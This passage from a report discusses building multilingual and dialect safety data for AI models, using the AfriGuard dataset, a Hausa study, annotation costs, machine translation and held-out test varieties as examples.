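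Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching principles and demonstrating good behaviour worked best together. More varied training also helped, even when only the system prompts and the descriptions of unneeded tools varied. For dialect, a developer could train on several varieties, explain the reasons for refusing in each response, and keep other varieties only for testing. If the model refuses as accurately in the held-out varieties as in the trained ones, adding more examples is probably unnecessary. If it does worse in a held-out variety, the developer can add examples of that variety and hold out another.

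### The cost of new examples

New examples in a dialect need to include harmless requests, so that the model does not treat the dialect itself as a sign of harm. *AfriGuard* has two harmful and two harmless prompts for each scenario. The prompts for a scenario about fake charities in Congo include a request for a fraudulent email and a question about how to register a charity legally.

The work also takes many people. *AfriGuard* employed three native speakers as annotators and a coordinator for each language, or 40 people in all. Staffing 50 English dialects the same way would take 200. To reduce the annotators' exposure to disturbing material, the team had Grok 3 write the prompts in English, then machine-translated them and asked annotators to correct the translations. This saves labour, but the prompts may not portray life in each country accurately. Annotators rated only about 85% of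 the Wolof scenarios as plausible, compared with nearly all of those in the other languages.

It is unclear how much the translations need to be corrected. In the Hausa study, adding 7,000 uncorrected translations improved supervised training, but it also more than tripled the amount of data. The team did not compare equal numbers of corrected and uncorrected examples, so the improvement may have come from the larger amount of data alone.

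Synthetic dialect text is even cheaper, but it can be a caricature of how people speak. A model trained on it could learn to refuse harmful requests in the imitated dialect and still miss those from real speakers.

With a limited budget, native speakers' time may be best spent writing the test set, so that developers can find out whether cheaper training data have worked. A test set generated by the same program as the training data could miss the problem.
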